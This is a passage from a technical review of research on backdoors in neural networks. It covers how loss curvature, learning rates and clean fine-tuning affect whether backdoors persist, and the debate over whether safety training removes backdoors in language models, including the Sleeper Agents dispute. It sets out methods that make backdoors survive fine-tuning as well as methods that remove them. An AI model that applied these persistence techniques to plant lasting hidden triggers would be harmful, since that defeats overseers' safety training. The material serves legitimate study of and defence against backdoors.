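Here $r$ is the length of the drift $d$, and $\lambda$ is the curvature of $L_b$ in that direction. A drift of 0.1 along a direction of curvature 400 raises the loss by ½ × 400 × 0.01 = 2.0. Along a direction of curvature 4, a drift of the same length raises it by 0.02. If the model originally gave the backdoor's next token a probability of 0.99, that probability falls to 0.13 in the sharp direction and to 0.97 in the flat one.

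The distance the weights can move before the backdoor fails is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so reducing the curvature $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 makes the basin ten times as wide. If clean training moves the weights steadily in one direction, the backdoor should then survive ten times as many steps. If the weights move randomly, the squared distance $r^2$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of steps the backdoor survives should be proportional to $1/\lambda$, and it should survive 100 times as many.

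In the Neurotoxin experiment on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature fell from 899 to 210. A rough calculation from this fall predicts that the backdoor should last 2.1 times as long under steady drift and 4.3 times as long under random drift. It actually lasted 2.4 times as long, which fits the curvature account, although it may also have lasted longer because clean training moved its weights less.

### Why the direction of drift matters

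A network's weight space has one independent direction per weight, and the loss can be sharp in some directions and flat in others. Researchers often report the largest curvature in any direction, or the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures over a full set of perpendicular directions. The trace determines how much adding random noise to the weights raises the loss on average.

These measures can lead to very different conclusions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of a billion weights moves a model a total distance of about 32. Along a single direction with curvature 400, this noise adds only 0.0002 to the expected loss, because very little of it lies in that direction. A drift of 0.1 entirely along the same direction adds 2.0.

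Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, define a basin by how much random noise a model can tolerate with almost no loss of benchmark performance. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning that stays inside such a basin should preserve earlier abilities. But loss consistently rose sharply in the worst directions, and fine-tuning designed to damage the model moved almost along those directions. The study concerns general capabilities, not backdoors, but it shows why a basin that looks wide under random noise may offer little protection against training that moves in a sharp direction.

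Measuring curvature in large models takes a lot of computation, so several papers on backdoors use Fisher information to measure how sensitive a model is to each weight. The Fisher information for a weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight.

### Narrow basins in small language models

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use curvature to explain why many language-model backdoors disappear during supervised fine-tuning. They trained backdoors into Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B with a standard set of instructions. The triggers were an unusual phrase, the word "DEPLOYMENT", and discussion of Joe Biden. The backdoors made the models insult the user or refuse to help.

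Zhao, Xie and colleagues moved each backdoored model's weights by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured the backdoor objective. After ordinary poisoning, the models were in a narrow, sharp basin. The researchers conclude that even the modest drift of later fine-tuning can push a model out of the region where backdoor loss is low and the attack success rate (ASR) is high.

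The plots cover only two directions in a space with at least 600 million dimensions. How well they predict forgetting depends on how closely those directions resemble the drift that fine-tuning causes. Because the team defines the backdoor objective on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, a rise in that objective could come partly from worse answers to clean inputs.

Deliberately changing the basin gives better evidence of cause than the plots alone. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, the team trained other versions of the backdoors so that the loss also stayed low at nearby weights, with extra smoothing where the backdoor was most sensitive, as measured by Fisher information. They then fine-tuned the models on trigger-free data for one of three tasks: classifying film reviews, solving math problems or following general instructions. The paper reports that the smoothed backdoors kept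 a high ASR across all the models, attacks and tasks, with competitive performance on clean inputs.

For comparison, the team used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing method that seeks weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss. They argue that SAM is less suitable because it treats all weights alike, while a backdoor depends mostly on a small, sensitive set of directions. If so, reducing sharpness in general would protect a backdoor less than reducing it along the directions the backdoor depends on.

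Research on unlearning suggests that flatness can also protect the removal of a behavior, so its effect is not specific to backdoors. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, found that SAM and other smoothing methods made it harder for later training to restore knowledge that a language model had unlearned.

### An earlier test in image classifiers

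Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim about image classifiers in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They followed a straight line in weight space from a backdoored ResNet-18 to a version fine-tuned on clean images. Along this line, the loss on triggered images rose and the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero, while clean loss and accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with a backdoor basin that is narrow in a direction where the clean loss is nearly flat.

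The team then tested two ways of making a BadNets backdoor last. One used SAM during backdoor training to find a flatter region. The other added a second training stage designed to prevent forgetting. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after four kinds of clean fine-tuning, including NAD (which trains the model to imitate the attention patterns of a cleaner copy) and fine-tuning with SAM. Every version had an ASR above 99% before this fine-tuning.

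| Backdoor training | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | NAD | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Flatter region only | 29% | 3% | 1% | 100% |
| Second stage only | 96% | 41% | 80% | 6% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seeking a flatter region did little by itself to help the backdoor survive ordinary fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, ASR was 3% with it and 2% without it, which could easily be variation between training runs. Flatness helped much more when combined with the second stage, raising ASR from 41% to 100%.

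A possible reason is that, in the quadratic formula, the rise in backdoor loss depends on both curvature and drift. Halving the drift or reducing the curvature to a quarter would cut the rise to a quarter, and doing both would cut it to a sixteenth. Pham and colleagues found that backdoored models trained with their combined method had much smaller gradients early in clean fine-tuning than ordinary ones. Part of the protection may therefore have come from less drift rather than a flatter backdoor loss.

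SAM may also have increased drift. The model trained only for flatness began with 90.2% clean accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary model, so it had more clean errors to correct. Any extra drift could have hidden some of the benefit of a flatter region.

The effect of fine-tuning with SAM is harder to explain. Fine-tuning with SAM removed the ordinary backdoor but left the flatter one at 100%, even though plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate reduced the flatter one to 29%. Perhaps fine-tuning with SAM works mainly by moving the model out of sharp regions, so it has little effect on a model already in a flat one. It reduced the backdoor with only the second stage to 6%, which fits that explanation.

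Ordinary backdoors also varied widely in how well they survived. On German traffic signs, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate left ASRs of 93%, 53%, 3% and 0.2% for four kinds of trigger, all in the same architecture. If sharpness explains these differences, the backdoors that disappeared should have had the sharpest losses along the fine-tuning path.

### Sharper minima in backdoored models

Other researchers use sharpness to explain how to remove a backdoor. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) compared backdoored and benign image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoored models had a larger maximum curvature and trace. Across four kinds of backdoor, this difference became clear during training as the models approached their final clean accuracy and ASR.

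Karim and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to learn two data distributions, clean and poisoned. They support this with a theorem in which the upper bound on the loss's curvature is higher for the backdoored model. But a higher upper bound does not imply higher curvature, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem.

Their removal method fine-tunes the model on a small clean data set while using Fisher information to guide it toward a smoother minimum. It also discourages changes to weights that matter for clean inputs. They report that it removed backdoors well across 14 attacks and five kinds of task, including image recognition and language generation.

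Removing a backdoor by searching for a smoother minimum doesn't show that sharpness kept it in place, because the search also moves the weights. That movement might itself remove the backdoor, since Wei and colleagues' D3 method removed image backdoors by rewarding distance from the original weights. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the smoothing method with an equally large change to the weights that does not reduce sharpness.

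These results seem at first to conflict. Karim and colleagues associate backdoors with sharp minima, while the work on durable backdoors associates survival with flat ones. Wu's discussion paper *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) describes data poisoning as preparing a wide basin, but also cites the sharper minima of backdoored models as a sign of the same preparation. Wu proposes tests of these ideas but does not report experiments on them.

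*BadCLIP++* (2026) studies backdoors in models that learn from images and text together. Wu concludes from it that a backdoor's persistence depends on the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, and would be unlimited at an angle of zero. But the bound in *BadCLIP++* on forgetting after one step of clean training also contains a curvature constant for the backdoor loss. Even with perfectly aligned gradients, that bound rules out a rise in backdoor loss only if the step is small enough.

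Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things:

| Work | Loss or performance examined | Directions | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* | Backdoor objective, defined on clean and poisoned examples | Two perpendicular directions | Ordinary language-model backdoors have narrow basins |
| Pham and colleagues | Clean loss and triggered loss, separately | Line to the fine-tuned model | Triggered loss rises while clean loss stays flat |
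| Karim and colleagues | Loss on the training samples | Sharpest direction, and sum over all directions | Backdoored models are sharper than benign ones |
| Wu | No single loss, and no new measurements | Not fixed | Persistent backdoors lie in low-curvature regions |
| Chen and colleagues | Benchmark performance, without backdoors | Random and worst-case | Wide in random directions, sharp in the worst |

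Karim and colleagues describe their result as sharpness with respect to clean data, but they computed the loss on the training samples, which include poisoned ones when the model is backdoored. The curvature of a combined loss is the weighted sum of the curvatures of its parts. Suppose 10% of the examples are poisoned, and the curvature in some direction is 4 for the clean loss and 400 for the backdoor loss. The combined curvature is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 400 = 43.6. The model would look about 11 times as sharp in that direction as a benign model with a curvature of 4, even though its clean loss is no sharper.

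This agrees with the finding that ordinary backdoors have narrow basins. It is also compatible with the claim that flatter backdoors last longer, because that claim compares backdoors only with one another. Even if every backdoored model were sharper than its benign counterpart, the flattest of them could still be the most persistent.

A backdoor at a sharp minimum of its loss can survive if clean training moves the weights only in directions where that loss is flat. The claims would conflict only if two studies measured the same loss in the same directions and found opposite effects of sharpness on whether a backdoor persists.

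### Rescaled weights and confident outputs

Sharpness also depends on the scale of a network's individual weights. For a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight $w$, an outgoing weight $v$ and no bias, multiplying $v$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But if the input and target are both 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature at a solution is $v^2 + w^2$, which rises from 2 when both weights are 1 to about 100 when $v$ is 10 and $w$ is 0.1.

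A difference in sharpness between a backdoored model and a benign one could therefore come partly from the scale of their weights. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) found that backdoor-related neurons in image classifiers often have larger weight norms. The paper's defense fine-tunes with SAM to shrink those norms, so it might work by changing scale as well as flatness.

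Using the actual drift from a fine-tuning run avoids much of this problem. The predicted rise in backdoor loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}H_b d$, where $d$ is the drift and $H_b$ contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss. This value stays the same if the drift and the curvature are rescaled together, and sharp directions in which the model did not move add nothing to it. But rescaling a network before fine-tuning can change the path training takes, so the prediction applies only to the run that produced the drift.

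A confident backdoor can also look extremely flat at its minimum and still fail after enough drift. Suppose a model chooses between a backdoor token and one alternative, and the backdoor token's score is higher by 10. The backdoor token then has a probability of 0.99995, and both the slope and the curvature of its loss with respect to the score gap are about 0.00005. The quadratic approximation predicts that closing the gap would raise the loss by about 0.003, but the actual rise is 0.69 because the curvature grows as the model becomes less confident. Measuring the loss some distance from the minimum, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues did, is more informative in such cases.

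A method that seems to widen a basin might instead be making the backdoor more confident. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found that a backdoor's strength before fine-tuning made a large difference to how well it survived in coding agents. Among versions with similar gradient compatibility (the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient), those with the highest initial backdoor loss kept an ASR of only 23% after clean fine-tuning, while those with the lowest kept up to 95%. A fair test of flatness would have to compare sharp and flat backdoors that start with the same loss.

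The same study shows that forgetting can begin without a sharp basin. In all three of its model sizes, the gradients of the original backdoor and of similar clean data pointed in partly opposite directions, so even a very small fine-tuning step on the clean data should raise the backdoor loss. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, that loss was at most about 0.00002 before fine-tuning, and its gradient was probably tiny too. For the attack success rate to fall from 100% to 20%, the gradient must have grown as the weights moved. The study's first-order analysis leaves out this growth, and the curvature at the starting point would probably underestimate it.

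## Experiments in which clean data did erase the backdoor

People who run an image classifier often fine-tune it again as their data change. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, counted how many of these updates a backdoor survives. Clean updates gradually weakened all three kinds of backdoor they tested. They tracked only the attack success rate (ASR), so their results show that the backdoors stopped working, but not whether they were erased or only suppressed.

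### Fifteen updates on drifting data

The team trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on half of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (photographs). They used the other half for 15 updates of five epochs each. Before each update, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees or shifted the colors of the photographs by another 2% of the color wheel, which gave the model new errors to correct. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

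The backdoors were a BadNets patch, a blended pattern and WaNet's slight warping. The team poisoned 10% of the images, either in the initial training data or in the first update, and used only clean data afterwards. They measured survival as the number of later updates, up to 14, during which ASR stayed above 50%, averaged over five models.

The attack success rate declined over the updates while clean accuracy held steady. Backdoors planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in the first update. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads the backdoor's features more widely through the network. Initial training also ran for 40 or 80 epochs, compared with five for an update, so the model may have learned those backdoors more firmly. Poisoning two or five updates in a row also usually made a backdoor last longer.

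Larger rotations and color shifts shortened survival. The tangent-kernel formula predicts this, because more drift means larger errors on the clean data.

Backdoors with more visible triggers lasted longer. Survival rose when the team enlarged the patch, strengthened the blended pattern or increased the warping. The nearly invisible WaNet backdoor lasted the shortest time. A stronger trigger may push the model's output further past the decision boundary, so clean training has to change that output more before the backdoor fails.

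The effect of the poison ratio was less regular. As the ratio rose from near zero, survival first increased, then fell, and eventually reached zero for every backdoor on both data sets. The initial increase may have occurred because some backdoors were weak from the start at low ratios. In their other experiments, the team made sure that backdoors in the initial model had an ASR of at least 99%, but they did not require this when varying the ratio.

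Li and colleagues do not explain the later fall. It resembles Min and colleagues' earlier finding that retraining the output layer removed backdoors at a ratio of 10% but not at 1%. Another possibility is that a model trained mostly on triggered images learns the clean task badly, so its first clean update involves large errors and large weight changes. Measuring clean accuracy at each ratio before the updates would help test this.

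### High learning rates

The default learning rate was 0.01. The team tested rates from 0.005 to 0.5, and no backdoor survived at 0.5. But a constant high rate also reduced accuracy on the clean task. After 15 updates, it had fallen from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs.

The team avoided most of this damage by raising the learning rate steadily from zero to 0.5 and then lowering it back to zero during each update. A single update usually removed the backdoor, even if the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row. Accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. The large steps presumably moved the weights away from the backdoor, and the small steps at the end let the model settle into a good solution for the clean task.

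Raising the number of epochs per update from five to 20 at the default learning rate of 0.01 had much less effect, shortening the backdoor's survival in most cases but only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the weights may be stuck in a local minimum. The comparison doesn't establish this, because training for 20 epochs only quadruples the product of learning rate and number of steps, whereas the rising and falling schedule multiplies it by 25. Matching that increase at the default rate would take 125 epochs per update.

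Weight decay may also have contributed. The team used a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum adds up recent gradients, which makes a steady push about ten times as strong. If each CIFAR-10 update used all 25,000 held-out images in batches of 512, it took about 245 steps. At a constant rate of 0.5, a weight that gets no gradient from clean data would then retain

$$(1 - 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.0005)^{245} \approx 0.54$$

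of its value after one update. With the changing schedule it would retain about 74%, and at the default rate about 99%. Decay was negligible in the earlier language-model example, but here it could weaken a backdoor noticeably within a few updates. Fast removal at a high learning rate therefore doesn't prove that clean gradients reached the backdoor's weights.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar benefit from high learning rates. In the first of the three situations they compared, a user downloads an image encoder, which turns images into features, and trains it for a new task. Researchers studying earlier attacks had usually assumed the user would freeze the encoder. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, one epoch reduced the ASR of a backdoor called BadEncoder from 99.8% to 12.7%.

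In the second situation, the user gives a pretrained classifier a new output layer. Ordinary fine-tuning for 100 epochs reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 94.5% to 22.1%. The team then repeatedly raised the learning rate to a high value and lowered it again, with lower peaks later in training. This reduced the ASR to 9.6% within three epochs, and the model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly.

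In the third and hardest situation, the user keeps the whole classifier and fine-tunes it on a clean version of its original training data. Ordinary fine-tuning did not always remove the backdoor, probably because the model made few errors on those images. Fine-tuning with the changing learning rate still worked, reducing the ASR of a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 8.2%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

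After the team had reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%, they trained the model on data in which 10% of the images had the trigger. ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level. A clean model that had gone through the same fine-tuning would have been a fairer control, but the difference suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed at least part of the backdoor rather than erasing it.

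### Why strong convexity guarantees removal

Li and colleagues also proved that clean fine-tuning eventually removes a backdoor if the clean and backdoor losses are strongly convex. A loss $L$ has this property if there is a positive constant $\sigma$ such that, for any two settings of the weights,

$$\big(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta')\big)\cdot(\theta-\theta') \ge \sigma\,\|\theta-\theta'\|^2$$

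This means the loss curves upward by at least $\sigma$ in every direction, so it has a single minimum. In the two-weight linear model, the clean inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) together give a $\sigma$ of about 0.12. With (1, 0) alone, the loss is flat along the trigger weight and the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof first limits how far poisoning can move the weights. Let $\theta_c$ be the minimum of the clean loss $L_c$, and let $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ be the minimum of $\alpha L_b + (1-\alpha)L_c$, where $\alpha$ is the poison ratio and $L_b$ is the backdoor loss. At $\theta_c$ the clean gradient is zero, so the gradient of the combined loss there is $\alpha\nabla L_b(\theta_c)$. At $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ the combined gradient is zero. The combined loss curves by at least $\alpha\sigma_b + (1-\alpha)\sigma_c$ in every direction, which gives

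$$\|\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_c\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_b(\theta_c)\|}{\alpha\sigma_b + (1-\alpha)\sigma_c}$$

The second part uses the known result that stochastic gradient descent on clean data, with a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_c t)$ at step $t$, brings the weights as close to $\theta_c$ as desired. Because the clean loss has only one minimum, the backdoored model ends at the same weights as a model that never saw the trigger. The backdoor is therefore erased in the strict sense, and no later test could distinguish the two models.

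The theorem also estimates how many steps this takes. If the two losses have the same $\sigma$, doubling the poison ratio doubles the estimate. The estimate is less reliable than the conclusion. Standard results for this kind of training bound the squared distance to the minimum, so reaching a distance $\varepsilon$ should take a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, not $1/\varepsilon$ as in the paper. The final formula also has a smoothness constant where the proof requires the length of a gradient.

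The loss of a large network is not strongly convex. Reordering the neurons alone gives many minima with the same loss, and clean data can leave some combinations of weights unconstrained, so fine-tuning can reach a minimum that keeps the backdoor. The theorem also assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, whereas the experiments used drifting data.

The theorem predicts that a higher poison ratio makes removal slower, but in practice, beyond a certain ratio, the networks lost their backdoors faster. The theorem explains why removal is certain in the simplest models, but it can't predict which backdoors a real network will lose.

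### New examples and repeated passes

The amount of clean data also matters in language models. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) put backdoors into BERT before it was trained for a particular task. A trigger made the model produce a fixed internal representation, which a classifier trained later would assign to one of its labels. They measured a backdoor's strength by how many times, on average, they had to insert the trigger into a text to change the model's answer, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor.

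The team fine-tuned the model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. For most triggers, the number of insertions hardly changed with small data sets. It began to rise at about 128,000 reviews, by which point some triggers had largely stopped working. With 512,000 reviews, the backdoor no longer worked.

When training instead repeated the same reviews for 25 epochs, most triggers weakened somewhat in the early epochs and then leveled off. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% from the first epoch on. Shen and colleagues argue that extra epochs add no new information once the model has converged, while new reviews keep changing the model.

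New reviews could do this in two ways. The model gets some of them wrong, and those produce larger gradients. New reviews can also constrain combinations of weights that the old reviews left free, as the second clean input did in the two-weight model.

We can calculate a limit on the second effect. If BERT behaved like a linear model of its weights, each review labeled positive or negative would constrain at most one combination of those weights. The usual 8,000 reviews would constrain at most 8,000 combinations, and 512,000 reviews at most 512,000. BERT has about 110 million weights, so even the larger set would leave most combinations free. It could remove the backdoor only if it constrained the combinations that the backdoor used.

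The comparison does not fully separate the effect of new data from that of extra training. If the 25-epoch run used the team's standard 8,000 reviews, the model processed 200,000 reviews, counting repeats. A single pass over 512,000 reviews is more than twice as much training. A better test would hold the number of training steps fixed and vary only the number of distinct reviews.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether rare words made better triggers. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 reviews in which the trigger word "the" occurred 40,124 times, yet an average of 1.7 extra insertions still changed the model's answer. The trigger word "useful" occurred only 128 times and required an average of 3.5 insertions. Ordinary uses of "the" did not set off the backdoor because the model responded only when the word appeared often enough in a text.

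A word's relevance to the task seemed to matter more than its frequency:

| Trigger word | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| great | 2,886 | 8.4 |
| one | 3,969 | 4.3 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.1 |

A possible reason is that "bad" occurs mostly in negative reviews, so its gradients keep pointing the same way. Words like "can" occur in both positive and negative reviews, so their gradients partly cancel. But we can't be sure that these differences come from forgetting without knowing how many insertions each word needed before fine-tuning.

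These backdoors were in the layers after the embedding table, not in the triggers' embedding rows. When the team gave the backdoored model an ordinary BERT's embedding table, its output on triggered text stayed the same, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. An ordinary BERT with the backdoored table did not show the backdoor. Every review can update the later layers, so a lack of gradients on rare embedding rows cannot explain why the backdoor survived small data sets.

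### Forgetting both tasks and relearning one

If a model keeps its backdoor because it makes few errors on clean data, one solution is to train it on wrong labels. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) first trained backdoored models on a few clean images with random wrong labels, changed every epoch, until the models classified few images correctly. They then trained the models on other clean images with the right labels until accuracy had nearly recovered. They expected the models to relearn the main task but not the backdoor.

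Their argument uses the tangent kernel and assumes that it stays constant. Training a network on clean inputs $X$ with labels $y$ then changes its output on any input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = K(x, X)\,\big[K(X,X) + \lambda I\big]^{-1}\,\big(y - f(X)\big)$$

Here $K(x,X)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $\lambda$ is a regularization constant. Only the last factor depends on the labels. It is close to zero when the labels are correct, because the model already classifies these images well, and large when they are wrong. Training on wrong labels should therefore change every output, including those on triggered images the defender has never seen.

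For the second stage, Zhu and colleagues apply the same formula to the correctly labeled images. Other clean images have a high kernel overlap with them, so the model regains its accuracy. They argue that triggered images have a low overlap, so the backdoor does not return.

An experiment supports the first half of the argument. The team took a VGG-16 image classifier with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% and trained it for one epoch on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, varying the number with wrong labels from 100 to 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, and ASR fell slightly faster.

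The theory assumes a constant kernel, but that assumption is least plausible when the weights change a lot, as they do with random labels. Zhu and colleagues also claim that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible with a given set of clean images, but large errors can cancel. For example, if two images affect the triggered output equally, errors of 1 and −1 leave it unchanged, while errors of 1 and 0 change it.

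Another problem is that both stages depend on the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. Wrong labels on clean images hardly affect the backdoor if the overlap is low, and if it is high, training on the correct labels may restore the backdoor. In the two-weight model, for example, training the clean input (1, 0) toward a wrong label and then back to the correct one restores both weights and therefore the backdoor.

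The same is true of any network with a constant kernel if the correctly labeled images cover all the directions in which the first stage moved the weights. Restoring the original outputs on those images then restores the original weights, including the backdoor. The backdoor can stay erased only if the first stage moved the weights in directions the second stage doesn't cover, or if the kernel changes. On CIFAR-10, the team used 50 images for the first stage and separate images for the second, so some of the first stage's change to the weights could have remained.

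Whatever the reason, the method worked well on standard backdoors. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Backdoor | Correctly labeled images, relative to the training set | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 10% | 100% | 2% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| TrojanNet | 10% | 100% | 3% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 99.8% | 9% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
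| Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 99% | 22% | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Natural | 1% | 83% | 58% | 96.5% | 95.6% |

TrojanNet is a small, separate network attached to the classifier to detect the trigger. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary further training on clean data against this attack, using the same ResNet-18. They measured fidelity, which is accuracy minus attack success rate, divided by the original accuracy. Ordinary training scored 40% and their method scored 96%.

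The method was less effective against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep the features of triggered inputs mixed with those of clean ones. It was least effective against the natural backdoor, a pattern the model had learned to rely on without any attacker. The natural backdoor's ASR fell further, to 31%, when the second stage used images from the test set. The model may have learned the pattern from regularities in its training images, in which case reusing those images would help restore it.

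The method also worked in language models from the TrojAI competition, a US government project on detecting backdoors. With clean data equal to about 0.1% of the training set, average fidelity was 88% and 89% in two sets of sentiment classifiers, compared with 64% and 63% for Fine-Pruning. In both sets, the attacker had trained only a classifier on top of a frozen language model, so the backdoor was in the last layers. In a third set, where training had changed all the weights, fidelity was 93%, compared with 67% for Fine-Pruning.

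Zhu and colleagues say their method disables a backdoor without removing every trace of it. In a VGG-16 model, the random labels mainly changed the layers near the output and left the early layers much as they were. The backdoor worked again when more than 4% of the examples in later fine-tuning contained the trigger.

### Conditions for complete removal

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* uses the same kind of theory to work out what complete removal would require. It defines removal as complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a never-backdoored model on both clean and triggered inputs. Assuming a constant kernel, the paper derives two conditions on the examples used for removal. Their gradients should be parallel to the weight change caused by the backdoor, with labels that push the opposite way, and perpendicular to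 the weight change caused by the clean task.

By this standard, clean images with random labels are a poor choice, because their gradients are mostly those of the clean task. This is consistent with Selective Amnesia, which needs a second stage because its first stage destroys the clean task along with the backdoor. The paper instead searches for small changes to clean images that set off the backdoor, and trains on the changed images with correct labels. This goes beyond ordinary clean fine-tuning because the changed images imitate the missing trigger.

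The conditions are hard to meet when the clean and backdoor tasks overlap, because removing the backdoor then also affects the clean task. The definition also concerns only outputs, so a backdoor that was suppressed rather than removed could satisfy it. The researchers therefore also ran Min and colleagues' retraining test on the repaired models.

Across ten backdoors in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one version of the method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 4%, and retraining raised it to 12%. Clean accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. Models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning had an average ASR of 17%, which retraining raised to 51%. The striped trigger was harder to remove permanently, as its ASR was below 1% after the method was applied but rose to 34% after retraining.

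Real triggered images with correct labels did slightly better on average. Accuracy was 87%, and ASR fell to 0.4%, then rose to 10% after retraining. But for the Reflection backdoor, whose gradient overlaps considerably with the clean task's, ASR rose from 3% to 71% after retraining. Even training on correctly labeled triggered images may therefore leave a backdoor that the model can quickly relearn.

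The table compares how each change in training affected backdoors and how much it reduced clean accuracy. The methods in the last two rows involve more than ordinary clean fine-tuning.

| Condition | Evidence | Effect on the backdoor | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated updates on drifting data | Li and colleagues, digits and photographs | Gradual weakening, faster with more drift | About the same throughout |
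| Constant learning rate of 0.5 | Li and colleagues | No backdoor survived an update | 99% to 91% on digits, 92% to 60% on photographs |
| Learning rate that rises to 0.5 and falls | Li and colleagues | Usually gone after one update | 99% on digits, 92% to 91% on photographs |
| Learning rate with repeated high peaks | Sha and colleagues, Blended on CIFAR-10 | ASR fell from 99.7% to 8.2% | 93.7% afterwards |
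| 25 epochs on the same reviews | Shen and colleagues, BERT | Some early weakening, then level | 94% to 95% after the first epoch |
| 512,000 different reviews | Shen and colleagues, BERT | No longer worked | No figure for this run |
| Random labels, then correct ones | Zhu and colleagues, Reflection and TrojanNet on three image data sets | ASR fell from nearly 100% to below 4% | Fell by at most 2.5 points |
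| Imitation triggers with correct labels | *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning*, ten backdoors | ASR fell from 97% to 4%, then rose to 12% after retraining | 90% to 84% |

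## Language models that keep behavior that later data does not contradict

In many of the experiments where clean training removed a backdoor, the model had large errors to correct or training changed its weights in large steps. Safety training may involve neither, since a language model can learn to answer ordinary questions well without changing its response to a trigger. In 2024, critics of the Sleeper Agents paper argued that this made the survival of its backdoors unsurprising.

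Hubinger and colleagues trained their models first on backdoor examples and then on helpful, harmless and honest answers. If they had shuffled the two data sets together, the models would have learned both behaviors, and nobody would have been surprised. The critics saw the real experiments as the same training in an unusual order, and concluded that the order had mostly made no difference.

They expected this partly because the trigger makes the two data sets compatible. Suppose the prefix A is always followed by B early in training and always by C later. No model can predict both, so learning C means unlearning B. But if A appears with a tag whenever B follows, one model can fit all the data by checking for the tag.

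They also pointed out that language models tend to keep what they learn in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) until that stage ends. Forgetting it must therefore take at least as much training as pretraining, and safety training is far shorter.

### Compatible data can still cause forgetting

The argument from compatibility is incomplete because, even when a model can fit both the earlier and later data, whether it does can depend on the order of training. In the earlier example of the two-weight linear model, training on the clean input alone with a target of 4 stopped at the weights (4, −3) and disabled the backdoor. The weights (4, −6) would also give 4 on the clean input while keeping the triggered output at −2, and training on a shuffled mixture of the two data sets would find them.

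Contradictory data causes forgetting more directly. If a model has learned that B follows A, training on an example in which C follows A immediately lowers B's score. When a tag distinguishes the two cases, the new training can lower B's score only through weights that both cases share.

The comparison with pretraining is also weak. Pretraining data are usually well mixed, so text that exercises an early skill keeps appearing, much like the replayed film reviews that protected a backdoor in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning data often contain nothing similar to the behavior that the model might lose. The backdoor also came from a short period of fine-tuning, and what a model learns that way may be easier to lose than what it learned in pretraining.

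There is some direct evidence that training order matters. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that language models forgot more of their safety tuning when training on other tasks came after it than when the order was reversed. The models also forgot more of the safety information about some groups of people than about others.

### The reply from the Sleeper Agents team

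Hubinger's team replied that their results do not fit any theory in which safety training always works or never works. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the size of the model, the type of safety training and the use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They agreed that the experiments can be described as being about data order, but said the same is true of all safety fine-tuning, which puts the good examples last.

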